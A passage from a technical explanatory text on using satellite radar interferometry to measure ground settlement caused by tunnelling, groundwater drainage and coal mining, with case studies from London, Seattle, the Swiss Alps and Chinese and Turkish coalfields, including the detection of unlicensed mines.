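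To find out why some places sank more than others, Liu and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to predict settlement from six properties of each place. They shuffled the values of one property at a time and noted how much worse the predictions became. The thickness of artificial fill and river sediment above the tunnel affected the predictions most, followed by the spacing between the tunnels, their depth, and the height of the buildings. This makes physical sense, because loose fill settles more than the siltstone beneath it. Two tunnels dug equally well can therefore cause very different amounts of settlement.

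Distance to the tunnel, by contrast, ranked near the bottom. This is surprising, because in the Gaussian model a point 25 m from the centreline sinks only about an eighth as much as a point directly above it. Perhaps nearly all the points lay close to the tunnels, or the free images blurred the profile. The ranking describes this stretch of Los Angeles and may not hold elsewhere.

The same project included an underground hall where trains can switch tracks. The cavern is 90 m long, 17.7 m wide and 11 m high, with its roof about 15 m below the street. Crews dug it in stages between May 2018 and March 2019. *Mapping Urban Excavation Induced Deformation in 3D via Multiplatform InSAR Time-Series* (2021) combines Sentinel-1 and COSMO-SkyMed data with L-band images from a NASA aircraft. The aircraft could fly in directions that satellites do not, which helped recover the missing north-south movement.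 The affected area measured about 200 by 150 m, far larger than the cavern's footprint.

Surveyors measured up to 18 mm of settlement above the cavern between June 2018 and February 2019. The radar showed the same overall pattern, but its readings at individual points differed from the surveyors' by as much as 11.5 mm, and by an average of 5.3 mm at the worst point. The largest errors were over the middle of the cavern, where the surveyors measured steady sinking but the radar showed it slowing or even reversing. Combining three radars did not prevent this underestimate. On the western side, the radar also recorded sinking from January 2018, months before work on the cavern began. The earlier tunnels and the open excavation for the station next door probably caused some of that sinking.

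### An ambiguous signal in Busan

Analysts cannot distinguish the effects of some tunnels from other signals in the radar data. In *Surface Displacement Monitoring for Urban Underground Transportation Infrastructure Construction*, Kim, Hwang and Park (2026) used 165 Sentinel-1 images from May 2015 to January 2021 to study a road tunnel across Busan, South Korea. The route passes beneath mountains and dense city districts. The ground is mostly volcanic rock and granodiorite, which is similar to granite, with softer river deposits in low-lying areas.

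They picked 68 control points well away from the tunnel and assumed these points were stable. Most varied within 10 mm, but three groups varied by up to 20 mm, and they suggest that excavation may have affected them. Either those points were not stable, or the error was larger than the settlement above a typical metro tunnel. In both cases, it would be hard to detect a centimetre of movement with confidence.

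Within a corridor 500 m wide along the route, most of the selected points rose or sank at a nearly steady rate, by up to 50 mm. Tunnel boring would instead cause a sudden step, and it should not raise the ground by 50 mm. The ground moved abruptly at some plant-covered places and construction sites in 2016 and 2018, and it also moved near a road junction and on the banks of a river. Settling river deposits, surface construction and changes in vegetation could all contribute, so the results do not isolate the tunnel's effect. Kim and colleagues conclude that the method is well suited to preliminary surveys and monitoring, and they sensibly advise sending ground teams wherever the surface moves by several millimetres a year.

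### The advantage of knowing the route

All of these analysts knew where the tunnel was before they examined the radar images. In London they drew profiles across it, and in Busan they selected points along it. In London and Los Angeles, they also knew when the tunnelling machines had passed. They therefore knew where to look when they found that radar and levelling agreed. Researchers have since tested whether software can pick out the London trough automatically.

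Some of the measurements themselves depended on knowing the tunnel's route. Giardina and colleagues corrected offsets in their building data by shifting all the points on a building until the one nearest to stable ground matched the Gaussian curve. Crossrail's staff recognised that the apparent rise between Whitechapel and Liverpool Street was false because they knew a tunnelling machine had just passed underneath. An analyst who did not know the route would have no curve to match and no strong reason to read the movement as sinking rather than rising.

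Having more points also produces more false alarms. At the density that Garcia Robles and colleagues obtained, an area of 5 by 5 km contains 620,000 points. With a random scatter of 2.5 mm, about 800 would appear to have sunk by more than 7.5 mm even if the ground had not moved. An analyst can reject most of these because neighbouring points did not move, but real settlement with a cause other than digging is harder to dismiss. The track at Whitechapel, beside a station site, was sinking by 8 mm a year before Crossrail's works could have affected it, and someone with only the radar data could easily have mistaken this for the start of digging.

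## Tunnels that drain groundwater: Seattle and the Swiss Alps

Some of the movement around Crossrail's shafts probably came from pumping groundwater rather than digging. Drainage can lower the ground over a much larger area than digging does. In Seattle, pumping to reach a broken tunnelling machine appears to have lowered about 20 km² of the city, and in the Swiss Alps a road tunnel through hard rock lowered a mountain pass by up to 12 cm.

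### How falling water pressure lowers the ground

Below the water table, the weight of the ground rests partly on the contacts between soil grains and partly on the water in the gaps between them. In 1923 the engineer Karl Terzaghi expressed the grains' share as

σ′ = σ − p

σ is the total stress, which is roughly the weight of everything above per square metre. p is the water pressure, and σ′ is the effective stress, the part that the grains carry. Pumping lowers p but hardly changes σ, so the load on the grains increases, they press closer together and the layer becomes thinner. In hard rock, most of the water that can move lies in fractures. Its pressure holds the walls of each fracture apart, and when the pressure falls the fracture closes slightly. The solid rock between fractures responds to only part of the change in pressure, so for rock engineers multiply p by a factor below 1.

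Preisig, Dematteis and colleagues (2013), in *Modelling Discharge Rates and Ground Settlement Induced by Tunnel Excavation*, give a simple estimate of the most that a layer can settle. Written in terms of pressure, it is

S = m · Δp · h

Here m is the compressibility (the fraction by which the layer shortens for each unit of added effective stress), Δp is the fall in water pressure and h is the layer's thickness. If pumping lowers the water level by 5 m, the pressure falls by about 0.05 MPa. A layer of clay 10 m thick with a compressibility of 0.1 per MPa then settles by 0.1 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.05 m, or 5 cm.

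The clay may take months or years to consolidate, because the pressure inside it falls only as water seeps out through its tiny pores. If the water pressure recovers, the effective stress falls and the ground rises again, as it does over flooded mines. Sand and gravel deform almost elastically and can recover all of the movement, but clay recovers only part of it because its particles have packed more closely together.

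### A broken boring machine in Seattle

Seattle replaced the Alaskan Way Viaduct, an elevated highway, with a tunnel dug by a machine 17.5 m in diameter, nicknamed Big Bertha. The machine broke down after running into unexpected ground conditions. To reach it, crews had to lower the groundwater before digging a shaft 37 m deep between October 2014 and January 2015. Wnuk, Zhou and Gutierrez (2024), in *Tunneling- and dewatering-induced rapid differential ground rebound and delayed subsidence*, compared the pumping history with five years of radar data.

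The deepest borehole in the area passed through fill, sand and gravel to a depth of 23.5 m, then hard silty clay to 46.6 m, then more sand and gravel to at least 122 m. The clay separates an upper aquifer from a lower one, and the crews pumped from both. Four wells inside the shaft and seven shallow wells around it removed at most 760 m³ of water a day. Four deeper wells, which reached 61 m, started on 8 November 2014 and removed 3,500 to 4,100 m³ a day. They ran until January 2016, long after the shaft was finished, and pumped out more than 1.5 million m³ in total. Within two months of their start, the water level in a deep well at a steam plant 850 m away had fallen by over 7.5 m.

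Images from RADARSAT-2, a Canadian C-band satellite, show that an oval area of about 0.4 km² sank by up to 3.5 cm between August 2014 and August 2015. Most of the sinking happened before the end of December 2014, at rates of up to 10 cm a year. It damaged a 400 m stretch of water main.

Wnuk and colleagues followed the later movement with 275 Sentinel-1 images from three tracks. The first image dates from 6 November 2014, five weeks after pumping began, so Sentinel-1 alone would have missed the start. In February 2015 crews switched off the wells inside the shaft. The ground then rose in some places and kept sinking in others, probably because the upper sand was recovering while the clay and the lower aquifer were still compacting.

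In late January 2016 the crews switched off the remaining wells, and the ground around the shaft began to rise immediately. By early August it had risen nearly 3 cm at one point, where the rate reached 17 cm a year for about six weeks. It rose faster than it had sunk, probably because the wells had started one after another over several weeks but stopped within two days. Even at 17 cm a year, the ground moves only about 6 mm between images taken 12 days apart, well below the 1.4 cm at which C-band readings become ambiguous. The effects of drainage are easier to follow by satellite than those of a boring machine because the ground moves more slowly; a boring machine can lower it by a centimetre within days.

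The rebound was very uneven. One place that had sunk by more than 3 cm hardly rose, and places less than 100 m apart differed by more than 2 cm. Wnuk and colleagues attribute most of the permanent settlement to clay layers, whose depth and thickness vary greatly under Seattle. The areas that rose most were not those that had sunk most, so the centre of a rising area on a radar map may not be directly above the pumps.

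A third movement was slower and spread much further. At the steam plant, the ground did not begin to sink until April 2015, five months after the deep wells started pumping, even though the water level there had fallen within weeks. It then sank by 2.4 cm over four years, or about 6 mm a year. Another point, 2.7 km from the shaft, had sunk by more than 2 cm by October 2018. The ground sank by up to 3 cm across an area of about 20 km², and some places were still sinking in July 2019, more than three years after the last pump stopped. The likely cause is that fine-grained soil within the lower aquifer drains more slowly than the gravel around it.

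The evidence that pumping caused the subsidence is weaker here than for the first bowl, because nobody knows the full extent and thickness of that soil. However, some places sank and then rose back to their original height, which loose fill settling under its own weight would not do. The size of the movement is also a little uncertain, because Wnuk and colleagues measured it relative to a large flat roof outside the first bowl. If the slower subsidence reached that building too, the ground sank more than the map shows. A satellite-positioning station in the area recorded movements of similar size and timing, so a large error is unlikely, at least there.

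### Twelve centimetres above the Gotthard road tunnel

Draining groundwater can also lower the surface above hard rock, although engineers long thought that drainage mattered only in soft ground because hard rock is so much stiffer. In 1998 the Swiss Federal Office of Topography completed a routine levelling survey of the road over the Gotthard Pass and found that a 10 km section had sunk by up to 12 cm since 1970. Between 1918 and 1970 the road had risen with the Alps by about 1 mm a year. In *Consolidation settlements above deep tunnels in fractured crystalline rock*, Zangerl, Evans and colleagues (2008) trace the sinking to the Gotthard road tunnel, which crews dug between 1970 and 1977 several hundred metres below the pass road.

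The measurement is sound, with a standard deviation of 4.8 mm at the lowest point. Settling soil cannot explain the result, because most of the surveyors' marks stand on bare rock or on concrete in direct contact with it. The area is also too large for a landslide. A separate, much less precise triangulation survey confirmed the trough and showed that it extended no more than 2 km to either side of the tunnel.

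Ground moving into the excavation caused the troughs in London, but it cannot explain 12 cm of settlement here. The main tunnel and the small safety tunnel beside it have a combined excavated cross-section of about 90 m². The Gaussian formula gives a trough less than 1 mm deep for a depth of 800 m, a volume loss of 1 per cent and a K of 0.5, the value for clay. Hard rock would normally lose even less volume.

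Drainage fits the evidence better. The sinking coincides with a 3 km stretch of tunnel through granitic gneiss, a hard crystalline rock, where steep faults occur about every 35 m. Crews estimated that water initially flowed into one 100 m section at about 300 litres a second. The flow later fell to 8 litres a second. An older railway tunnel to the east crosses the same faults, but little water entered it, perhaps because it passes through a different type of gneiss.

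Zangerl and colleagues used a version of the one-dimensional estimate to see how soft the rock would have to be. With their values for granite, it becomes

S ≈ 0.25 · Δp · h/K

where K is the bulk modulus, a measure of resistance to compression. Suppose the pressure fell by 2.5 MPa, equivalent to 250 m of water, through 1,000 m of rock. If the whole mass were as stiff as an unbroken piece of granite, with K = 25 GPa, the surface would sink by only 2.5 cm. To produce 12 cm, K has to be about 5 GPa, a fifth of that value.

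Fractures could supply much of the missing compression. If horizontal fractures lay 1 m apart throughout the 1,000 m, each would need to close by only about 0.1 mm to add the other 9.5 cm. But most of the large faults at the Gotthard are steep, and closing a steep fault narrows the rock sideways more than it lowers it. For elastic closure to explain the whole 12 cm, the fractures or the rock between them would also have to be unusually soft. Zangerl, Eberhardt and Loew (2003) had already found in computer models that the solid rock between the fractures contributed to the settlement too. Some permanent slip along the fractures probably added to the settlement.

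In 2000, the springs on the mountain still emerged at 2,200 to 2,300 m, near the most productive faults. The water entering the tunnel there was warm and old, which suggests that it rose from below. Nobody had recorded the level of the springs before the tunnel was built, so it may have dropped somewhat, but a large fall in the water table is unlikely. Pressure changes at depth can therefore make the ground sink by more than a decimetre, even where streams and springs near the surface keep flowing.

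The two surveys were 28 years apart, so nobody knows when in that period the road sank. The usable radar archive begins in 1991, more than a decade after crews finished the tunnel.

### Alpine tunnels in the radar archive

By the mid-1990s, when crews were digging a headrace tunnel (which carries water to a hydroelectric plant) in another part of the Swiss Alps, satellites were recording suitable images. *Surface subsidence and uplift above a headrace tunnel in metamorphic basement rocks* (Strozzi, Delaloye and colleagues, 2011) reports ground movement in two places, more than 2,000 m above sea level, where the tunnel drained metamorphic rock 200 to 400 m below the surface.

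At one site, a trough formed along the tunnel's route between August 1995 and August 1996. It was about 4 cm deep, measured along the satellite's line of sight. Ascending and descending passes gave similar values, so the ground had moved almost straight down. At the other site, the ground sank in a symmetrical cone, also by about 4 cm, between 1995 and 1997. The two passes gave different values there, so some of the movement was horizontal.

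After contractors lined the tunnel with permeable concrete segments, both places rose by about 1 cm between 1997 and 1999, and water pressures in nearby deep wells partly recovered. The sequence resembles Seattle's, but it happened in hard rock. The rise is strong evidence that drainage caused the earlier sinking, since a landslide would not reverse when the water pressure rose. The study appeared more than a decade after the ground had moved, so the images remained useful long after construction.

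The Gotthard Base Tunnel is a railway tunnel 57 km long and up to about 2.4 km deep. Strozzi, Caduff and colleagues used satellite radar to map widespread subsidence associated with its construction and to follow how it developed over time (*Widespread surface subsidence measured with satellite SAR interferometry*, 2017). They note that a few centimetres of settlement can threaten an arch dam above a tunnel. *Groundwater drainage-induced rock mass deformation during the Gotthard Base Tunnel excavation* (2022) reports surface displacements of up to 10 cm during and after construction.

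Stable ground in earlier images does not prove that a tunnel caused later sinking. *Potential link between mountain subsidence and water discharge from a tunnel* describes a hill in north Iceland that sank by about 10 mm between the summers of 2015 and 2016, then by about 5 mm a year until 2020. Envisat images from 2004 to 2010 show no subsidence there. A tunnel beneath the hill was discharging water, which is a reasonable explanation for the sinking, but the study describes the link only as potential.

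Natural changes in groundwater also move the rock. Near the Gotthard Base Tunnel, surveyors began measuring several years before the crews arrived and found that snowmelt raised the water level inside the mountain and deformed the surface reversibly each year. ISSMGE's *Gotthard Base Tunnel* (2024), a case history from the international society for ground engineering, says that fissured rock can behave this way without any tunnel. An analyst comparing a spring image with an autumn one could mistake this seasonal movement for the start of drainage. Comparing August images from different years, as at the headrace tunnel, largely avoids the problem.

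### How far the movement spreads

The size of the gap around a new tunnel limits the volume of the trough when soil moves into that gap, but not when the ground settles through drainage, which depends on how much ground loses water pressure. If the Gotthard trough were a shallow cone over an ellipse 10 km long and 4 km wide, its volume would be about 1.3 million m³. Crews removed roughly 0.8 to 1.1 million m³ of rock along the same 10 km. The cone is a crude model and 4 km is the maximum width, but the volume loss could be around 100 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent at Crossrail.

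A fall in pressure can travel a long way through hard rock because faults act as channels. Zangerl and colleagues estimate the time it takes to travel a distance r along a fault as

t = r²/(2.25D)

where D is the fault's diffusivity, which measures how quickly pressure changes spread through it. With D = 0.1 m²/s, close to a value from boreholes in similar rock in Germany, the drop in pressure travels 800 m in about a month and 2 km in about seven months. From the fault, it spreads more slowly through smaller fractures and into the solid blocks between them. Blocks 10 m across drain within hours to a month. In the slowest case that Zangerl and colleagues considered, with very tight rock and 100 m between channels, it takes about eight years. The surface may therefore begin to sink while the tunnel is still some distance away and continue long after it has passed.

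The most damaging example began in autumn 1978 at the Zeuzier dam in western Switzerland. Crews were digging an exploratory tunnel for the planned Rawyl road tunnel about 1.5 km away when pendulums inside the 156 m high dam showed that it was bending upstream. Up to 1,000 litres of water a second had entered the tunnel through small faults. The dam site sank by 13 cm, the valley sides moved about 7.5 cm closer together, and cracks appeared in the concrete. The operators had to empty the reservoir and spend several years on repairs. The Swiss federal government's *Effet de drainage des massifs rocheux et conséquences* puts the width of the bowl of sunken ground at 2 to 3 km. It also notes that local geology and terrain can make such a bowl asymmetrical, so its lowest point is not always directly above the tunnel.

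The amount of water that enters a tunnel is a poor guide to how far the ground will sink. Preisig and colleagues compiled figures for several Alpine tunnels, including these:

| Tunnel | Ground | Largest inflow, litres a second | Fall in water level | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gotthard road tunnel | fractured crystalline rock | 300 | unknown | 12 cm |
| Rawyl exploratory tunnel | fractured limy schist | over 1,000 | 230 m | 12 cm |
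| La Praz exploratory tunnel | fractured sandy schist | 40 | 90 m | 5 cm |
| Lötschberg railway tunnel | limestone and loose sediment | unknown | 60 m | 19 cm |

The Rawyl tunnel let in more than 25 times as much water as La Praz, but the ground above it sank only about two and a half times as far. One reason is that the supply of new water varies. Under a lake, water from above can replace much of what the tunnel removes, so the inflow continues and the pressure falls less. An isolated body of fractured rock can run almost dry after an initial burst, and the ground above then sinks more. Fractures also close as they drain, which reduces the later flow. Preisig and colleagues calculate that, with a starting pressure equivalent to 1,000 m of water, this closure can cut the steady flow to about a third of what it would be if the fractures stayed open. A tunnel that now takes in little water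 may therefore already have lowered the ground by several centimetres.

At La Praz, in the French Alps, stiff rock settled by several centimetres because such a great thickness of it drained. Preisig and colleagues modelled the fractured schist as 400 m thick, with a compressibility of 0.0001 per MPa, a thousandth of the value in the clay example. A fall of 90 m in the water level lowers the pressure by about 0.9 MPa, so the simple formula gives 0.0001 × 0.9 × 400 = 0.036 m, or about 3.6 cm. The measured settlement was about 5 cm. This comparison checks only the order of magnitude, because Preisig and colleagues had adjusted their model to local measurements and the pressure did not fall evenly through the rock.

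Soft sediment on top of hard rock can make the settlement even larger. Zangerl and colleagues mention a tunnel in Oslo where the fractured bedrock acted mainly as a drain and the marine clay above it consolidated. Sediment may also explain why the Lötschberg tunnel caused the largest settlement in the table even though the water level fell least there.

Some mountain tunnels do not lower the surface measurably. For the same Lötschberg project, contractors dug a 4 km access tunnel at Ferden, near another arch dam. Much less water entered than geologists had forecast, and according to the Swiss federal government, about six rounds of surveying found no unusual movement. The surveys took place during construction, so they would have missed any later settlement.

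### Sealing the rock with grout

Because the loss of water pressure causes the settlement, engineers try to keep water out of the tunnel. They drill holes into the surrounding rock and inject grout, which hardens in the fractures. The water outside the sealed zone then keeps more of its pressure. The compensation grouting at Crossrail, by contrast, lifted ground that was already settling.

The Gotthard Base Tunnel passes near three arch dams, and after Zeuzier its builders set limits on drainage. Near the Nalps dam, they allowed the rock to lose at most 456,000 m³ of water for each 500 m of tunnel dug in 12 months, an average of about 14 litres a second. The western tube initially took in 13 litres a second near the dam, and two months later it was still taking in 7 to 8, about half the total allowance. ISSMGE reports that crews needed 100 working days to reduce the flow to 3 litres a second.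 *Grouting works at the Gotthard Base Tunnel* (Ehrbar, Wildbolz and colleagues, 2013) confirms that this work was meant to protect the dam.

The ground still sank, and surveyors detected settlement 500 to 1,000 m ahead of the advancing tunnel. The settlement increased most once the tunnel was about 1 km past. A forecast corrected with measurements from 2015 gives an eventual settlement of 62 ± 5 mm at Nalps and a valley closure of 20 mm, well within the 90 mm of closure that the dam could tolerate. It is uncertain how much further the ground would have sunk without grout, because the rock had lost water before the crews sealed it and some water continued to drain afterwards.

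The builders did not try to seal the rock near the Santa Maria dam, which is about 2.5 km from the tunnel. They expected only small inflows there but judged that stopping them would take unreasonable effort. They monitored the dam instead, and between 2010 and 2011 it settled about 9 to 15 mm.

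## Mines: subsidence, later uplift and unlicensed digging in China

Tunnel builders support the surrounding ground because people will use the tunnel for decades, but many coal miners let the roof collapse behind them, and the surface above can sink by tens of centimetres within months. Satellite radar easily detects movement this large but often measures it inaccurately. Coalfields also provide the closest precedent for finding concealed excavations, because researchers in Turkey and China have used radar to look for unlicensed coal mining.

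### How a longwall mine lowers the ground

In longwall mining, a machine moves along a wall of coal, typically 200 to 300 m long, and shears off a slice at each pass. A row of hydraulic supports holds up the roof over the miners. After each slice, the supports move forward and the roof behind them collapses into the emptied space. Broken rock takes up more room than solid rock, so the rubble soon fills the space and props up the layers above, which sag and crack without falling. The ground surface sinks into a bowl that is wider than the panel, the mined block of coal, and less deep than the thickness of the coal removed.

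Engineers use two numbers to describe how deep the bowl is and how far it extends beyond the panel. The subsidence factor is the greatest subsidence divided by the thickness of coal removed, for a panel wide enough to let the bowl reach its full depth. The angle of draw is the angle between the vertical and a line from the edge of the panel up to the edge of the bowl, which engineers usually place where the ground has sunk by 10 mm.

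*Mining-Induced Subsidence Boundary Delineation Using Dual-Feature Clustering of InSAR-Derived Deformation Gradient* (2025) simulates a panel 500 m long and 300 m wide at an average depth of 500 m, with 2 m of coal removed. The subsidence factor is 0.3, which is low compared with the 0.5 to 0.9 common where the rock above the coal is softer. If the panel were very wide, the surface would sink by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 m. It sinks less here because the panel is narrower than it is deep, so the coal left at its sides still carries some of the weight above the panel.

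The simulation uses the probability integral model, a standard method in China. It adds up many small bell-shaped troughs like those above tunnels, one for each piece of coal removed. At the centre of a rectangular panel, the sum is

S = q·m · erf(√π·a/2r) · erf(√π·b/2r)

Here q is the subsidence factor and m is the thickness of the coal. The error function, erf, rises from 0 for a very narrow panel to nearly 1 for a wide one. r is the depth divided by a constant for the local rock, here 500/1.79, or 279 m. The lengths a and b are the panel's dimensions minus 20 m at each edge, where the roof overhangs without falling, so they are 460 and 260 m. Ignoring the slight tilt of the seam, S is 0.6 × 0.96 × 0.76 m, or about 44 cm.

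In the same model, the ground has sunk by 10 mm at a distance of about 200 m beyond the ends of the panel, which gives an angle of draw of about 22 degrees. The bowl measures roughly 900 by 730 m. Its volume is about 24 per cent of the volume of coal removed, compared with a volume loss of 0.7 per cent at Crossrail. A more typical subsidence factor would make the difference larger.

The angle of draw varies widely. *Evaluation of InSAR and TomoSAR for Monitoring Deformations Caused by Mining* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2014) compared radar maps with the mining schedule of one longwall panel at the Xishan coalfield in Shanxi, northern China. The ground ahead of the miners began to sink when its horizontal distance from them was about equal to their depth, which corresponds to an angle of 44 to 47 degrees from the vertical. The miners were working the lower seams after removing much of the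 coal above, and already broken rock probably transmits movement more easily.

*Spaceborne radar interferometry for mine subsidence monitoring in Australia* notes that the deepest part of the bowl normally lies directly above the removed coal. A mining bowl is therefore a better guide to the excavation's position than the bowls caused by drainage in Seattle and the Alps, which can be lopsided or extend for kilometres.

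Analysts can also run the model backwards to estimate the position and depth of unknown workings from the shape of the bowl. The depth estimate is less reliable because it depends on the rock constant. If the true constant in the example were 20 per cent higher than the analyst assumed, the workings would be 20 per cent deeper than estimated.

### Mines that leave pillars standing

In a room-and-pillar mine, miners remove only part of the coal and leave the rest as pillars to hold up the roof. Suppose they take half the coal from a seam 3 m thick at a depth of 100 m. The rock above exerts a pressure of about 2.5 MPa, so the stress on the pillars doubles to about 5 MPa. If the coal has a stiffness of 2,000 MPa, a plausible value, the added 2.5 MPa shortens the pillars by 2.5/2,000 of their height, or just under 4 mm. The surface sinks by about the same amount, plus whatever comes from the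 roof bending and the pillars pressing into the floor.

This is about a hundredth of the subsidence in the longwall example, and a map of surface movement might not show it. The ground may then stay almost still for years. But coal pillars can weaken as they crack, dry out or stand in water, and when one fails, the pillars around it carry its load. Collingwood Park, a suburb west of Brisbane, subsided after the disused mine beneath it partly collapsed. Stable ground in a radar archive therefore does not rule out an old mine below.

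### Too many fringes

The bowl in the longwall example is 44 cm deep. For a satellite looking down at 35 degrees from the vertical, that is 36 cm along the line of sight, or 13 C-band fringes. At its steepest, the surface drops by about 1.9 mm per metre. If all the movement happened between two images, neighbouring Sentinel-1 pixels 20 m apart would differ by about 32 mm along the line of sight. That is more than twice the C-band limit for unwrapping, so the software would miss whole cycles and make the bowl look too shallow.

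A mine removing 5 m of coal at a depth of 250 m, with a subsidence factor of 0.8, would produce slopes more than ten times as steep. Averaging neighbouring pixels does not help, because it makes each pixel wider and increases the phase difference between pixels. Even at full resolution, the phase would change by more than a full cycle within a single pixel. The echoes from the pixel's near and far sides would then partly cancel, and coherence would fall to almost nothing. Cracks, ponds and repairs to damaged fields also reduce coherence.

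Liu and colleagues ran into this problem at Xishan, where they used 21 X-band images from TerraSAR-X. Between April and November 2012, a satellite-positioning receiver in one bowl recorded 36 cm of sinking, while the radar series showed 16 cm. The radar's slanted view can explain only about 4 cm of the gap. The rest equals roughly ten missed cycles. Persistent-scatterer processing did no better, and left blank areas where the ground was sinking fast. A blank patch in an otherwise well-measured landscape may therefore be a sign of fast sinking, though lakes, woods and building sites leave blanks too.

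Analysts can reduce the problem by using images taken closer together, so that the ground moves less between them, or images with smaller pixels. Both helped at Xishan, where TerraSAR-X's 11-day repeat and fine resolution let the team track subsidence that reached about 40 cm in half a year in places, despite the short wavelength.

A longer wavelength helps more. The 32 mm difference in the example is well within the L-band limit. At Xishan, a pair of L-band images taken 46 days apart showed decimetres of subsidence. A C-band pair spanning 140 days, including those 46, showed only centimetres. The satellites viewed the area from different directions, but this can hardly explain a tenfold difference. SPIE's *Satellite radar reveals land subsidence over coal mines* describes the same pattern elsewhere, with C-band images missing the subsidence at the centre of the bowl.

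In *Large Gradient Subsidence Monitoring in Mining Area Based on LuTan-1 SAR Images* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used LuTan-1, a Chinese L-band system, because steep subsidence had limited what ordinary InSAR could measure over coal mines. Several of them work at the satellite centre of China's natural resources ministry.

When even L-band phase fails, analysts can use offset tracking, which compares amplitudes instead of phases. The software takes a small patch of the earlier image and searches the later one for the best match to its pattern of bright and dark pixels. The distance between the two positions is the movement. The method doesn't count phase cycles, so a drop of several metres causes no ambiguity. It also measures movement along the satellite's track, roughly north-south, which InSAR barely detects.

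Offset tracking is much less precise. It typically measures movement to about a tenth of a pixel, or somewhat better where the pattern is sharp. A tenth of a pixel is around 30 cm for an image with 3 m resolution, and more for Sentinel-1. The patch also has to contain many pixels, which blurs narrow features. Over a longwall mine, analysts can use offsets in the deep centre of the bowl and phase near its edge. Offset tracking is too coarse to measure the ground above a metro tunnel sinking by a centimetre.

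These difficulties mostly affect the measured depth. Liu and colleagues could still map the edge of the subsiding area, where the ground moves slowly and the phase is easy to follow. Anyone looking for an unknown mine needs its location far more than the exact depth.

### Ground that rises after a mine floods

Working mines pump out groundwater. When they close and the pumps stop, water fills the old workings and the cracked rock around them. The rising water pressure reduces the effective stress, as it did when Seattle's wells stopped pumping. Clay minerals in the rock can also swell as they take up water. The surface may then rise for years.

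Tomás Jover, Álvarez-Fernández and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring ground uplift in an abandoned mountainous coal mine*, tracked uplift over the Candín and Fondón mines in northern Spain, where an operator now uses the flooded workings for geothermal energy. The ground began to rise in 2016, at more than 10 mm a year in places. It had risen over 4 cm by 2019, then slowed to less than 2 mm a year until 2023. The largest movements were near the Fondón shaft. The data for the later years came from the European Ground Motion Service, which publishes ready-made movement maps, so anyone could have seen these movements without processing radar images.

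Those rates are typical. *Long-term Impact of Coal Mining on Surface Movement* gives 5 to 15 mm a year as the most common range in its observations, with a total of 0.5 m in some areas. It attributes the subsidence to collapse and the uplift to flooding, and so argues against some European researchers' treatment of uplift as the ground springing back by a fixed percentage of the earlier subsidence. The places that sank most may not rise most, and ground well outside the mined area can also rise.

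Uplift can also show when a mine stopped pumping. Even and Kutterer (2025), in *Post-mining displacement monitoring with InSAR in the eastern Ruhrarea and Ibbenbüren*, fitted each point's movement with straight lines joined at a break. At Ibbenbüren in Germany, the ground sank rapidly during the last months of mining, then lifted as the mine water rose, and the breaks occurred on the same dates across the mine. At the Heinrich-Robert mine, the dates varied from place to place, so a break at one point there would not reliably indicate when events happened elsewhere underground.

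### Comparing subsidence with maps of legal mines

To find unlicensed mines, analysts compare subsidence bowls with maps of licensed mines and investigate any bowl that does not match a licensed mine, because a bowl alone does not show whether the mining was legal.

In *Detecting Illegal Mining Activities Using DInSAR*, Kutoglu, Akcin and colleagues (2008) used radar interferometry to look for illegal mines around Zonguldak, Turkey's main hard-coal district. Inspectors had struggled to find them on the steep, forested slopes. The team compared two images taken 132 days apart, in May and September 1995, by JERS-1, a Japanese L-band satellite that operated until 1998. The images showed five areas of movement, the largest of which had moved by 204 mm.

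Landslides are common there, so the team checked the state coal company's production maps. Four of the five areas lay above legal workings of 1995. The fifth, at Karadon, had moved by over 130 mm but lay outside those workings, and the team found people mining there when they visited.

The visit found a mine at one of the five suspected sites, but the evidence is incomplete. Private companies also held permits in the district, and the team had not yet checked where they were working. The satellite took the images in 1995, 13 years before the paper appeared, so a mine that was active when the researchers visited may not have existed then. A landslide could have caused the movement instead. Any ground check of an old radar signal faces this difficulty, although investigators may be able to date a mine's debris and tunnels.

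Some coalfields contain hundreds of mines, too many for a person to examine easily. *RADAR INTERFEROMETRY FOR SAFE COAL MINING IN CHINA*, by Ge, Chang and colleagues, describes a district of about 570 km² in northern China with around 500 collieries. One reason for monitoring the district by radar was to prevent illegal mining. L-band images from ALOS captured the rapid subsidence better than C-band images from Envisat, but the ALOS images taken between June and September were noisier, perhaps because crops were growing.

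Hu, Ge and colleagues (2010), in *Designing an Illegal Mining Detection System based on DinSAR*, noted that it is hard to pick out every mine routinely from such large interferograms, and proposed software to do it. In *An Underground-Mining Detection System Based on DInSAR* (2013), they described a system that recognises mines by the shape, position and development over time of their subsidence bowls. It looks for steep changes in movement from pixel to pixel, which mark the sides of a bowl, then discards bowls whose outlines have an implausible shape or orientation. Analysts can compare the remaining bowls with the boundaries of approved mines. Hu and colleagues tested the system over an Asian coalfield and judged it reliable and cheap.

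The steepness threshold for identifying the side of a bowl comes from experience in one area and may not suit another. *Mining-Induced Subsidence Boundary Delineation Using Dual-Feature Clustering of InSAR-Derived Deformation Gradient* proposes using the direction of the slope as well. On each side of a bowl, neighbouring pixels slope the same way, towards the centre, whereas in noise the directions are scattered. The software groups pixels by steepness and by direction, without a fixed threshold for either, then combines the results.

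In two field tests, the method scored 0.92 and 0.87 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the reference outline and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These scores measure how well it traced subsidence bowls in areas already known to contain mines, but not how often it would raise false alarms when searching unfamiliar terrain. Researchers have also trained neural networks to find mining subsidence bowls in interferograms.

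### Coal mines under houses in Yangquan

Yangquan, also in Shanxi, has coal close to the surface, and people there have dug it from inside their own houses to avoid inspectors. Between 2012 and 2013, miners took more than 600 tonnes from beneath homes in one suburban village. Chinese researchers had previously searched satellite photographs for the roads and buildings that usually surround a mine, but this approach fails when the entrance is indoors, because the mine looks like an ordinary house from above.

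In 2018, Xia, Wang and colleagues combined interferograms with digital maps to look for illegal mines in Yangquan and reported good results. But their method, like that of Hu and colleagues, needs a visible subsidence bowl in the interferogram, and a small mine may not produce one. *Combined PS-InSAR Technology and High-Resolution Optical Remote Sensing* (2023) therefore looked for movement in individual houses. The buildings that hid the shafts were also good persistent scatterers.

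The team studied Shandi, a village on the edge of Yangquan, in 20 L-band images from the Japanese satellite ALOS, taken between December 2006 and January 2011. Software traced the outlines of buildings in satellite photographs from 2008 and 2010, and the team kept only the radar points that fell inside them. A house then had to pass three tests:

- It sank by at least 10 mm between two successive images.
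- It sank unusually fast compared with points within 100 m. The software calculated the ratio of its settlement to each neighbour's and averaged the results. The average had to exceed the mean for the area by more than one standard deviation.
- It sank by more than 80 mm in total.

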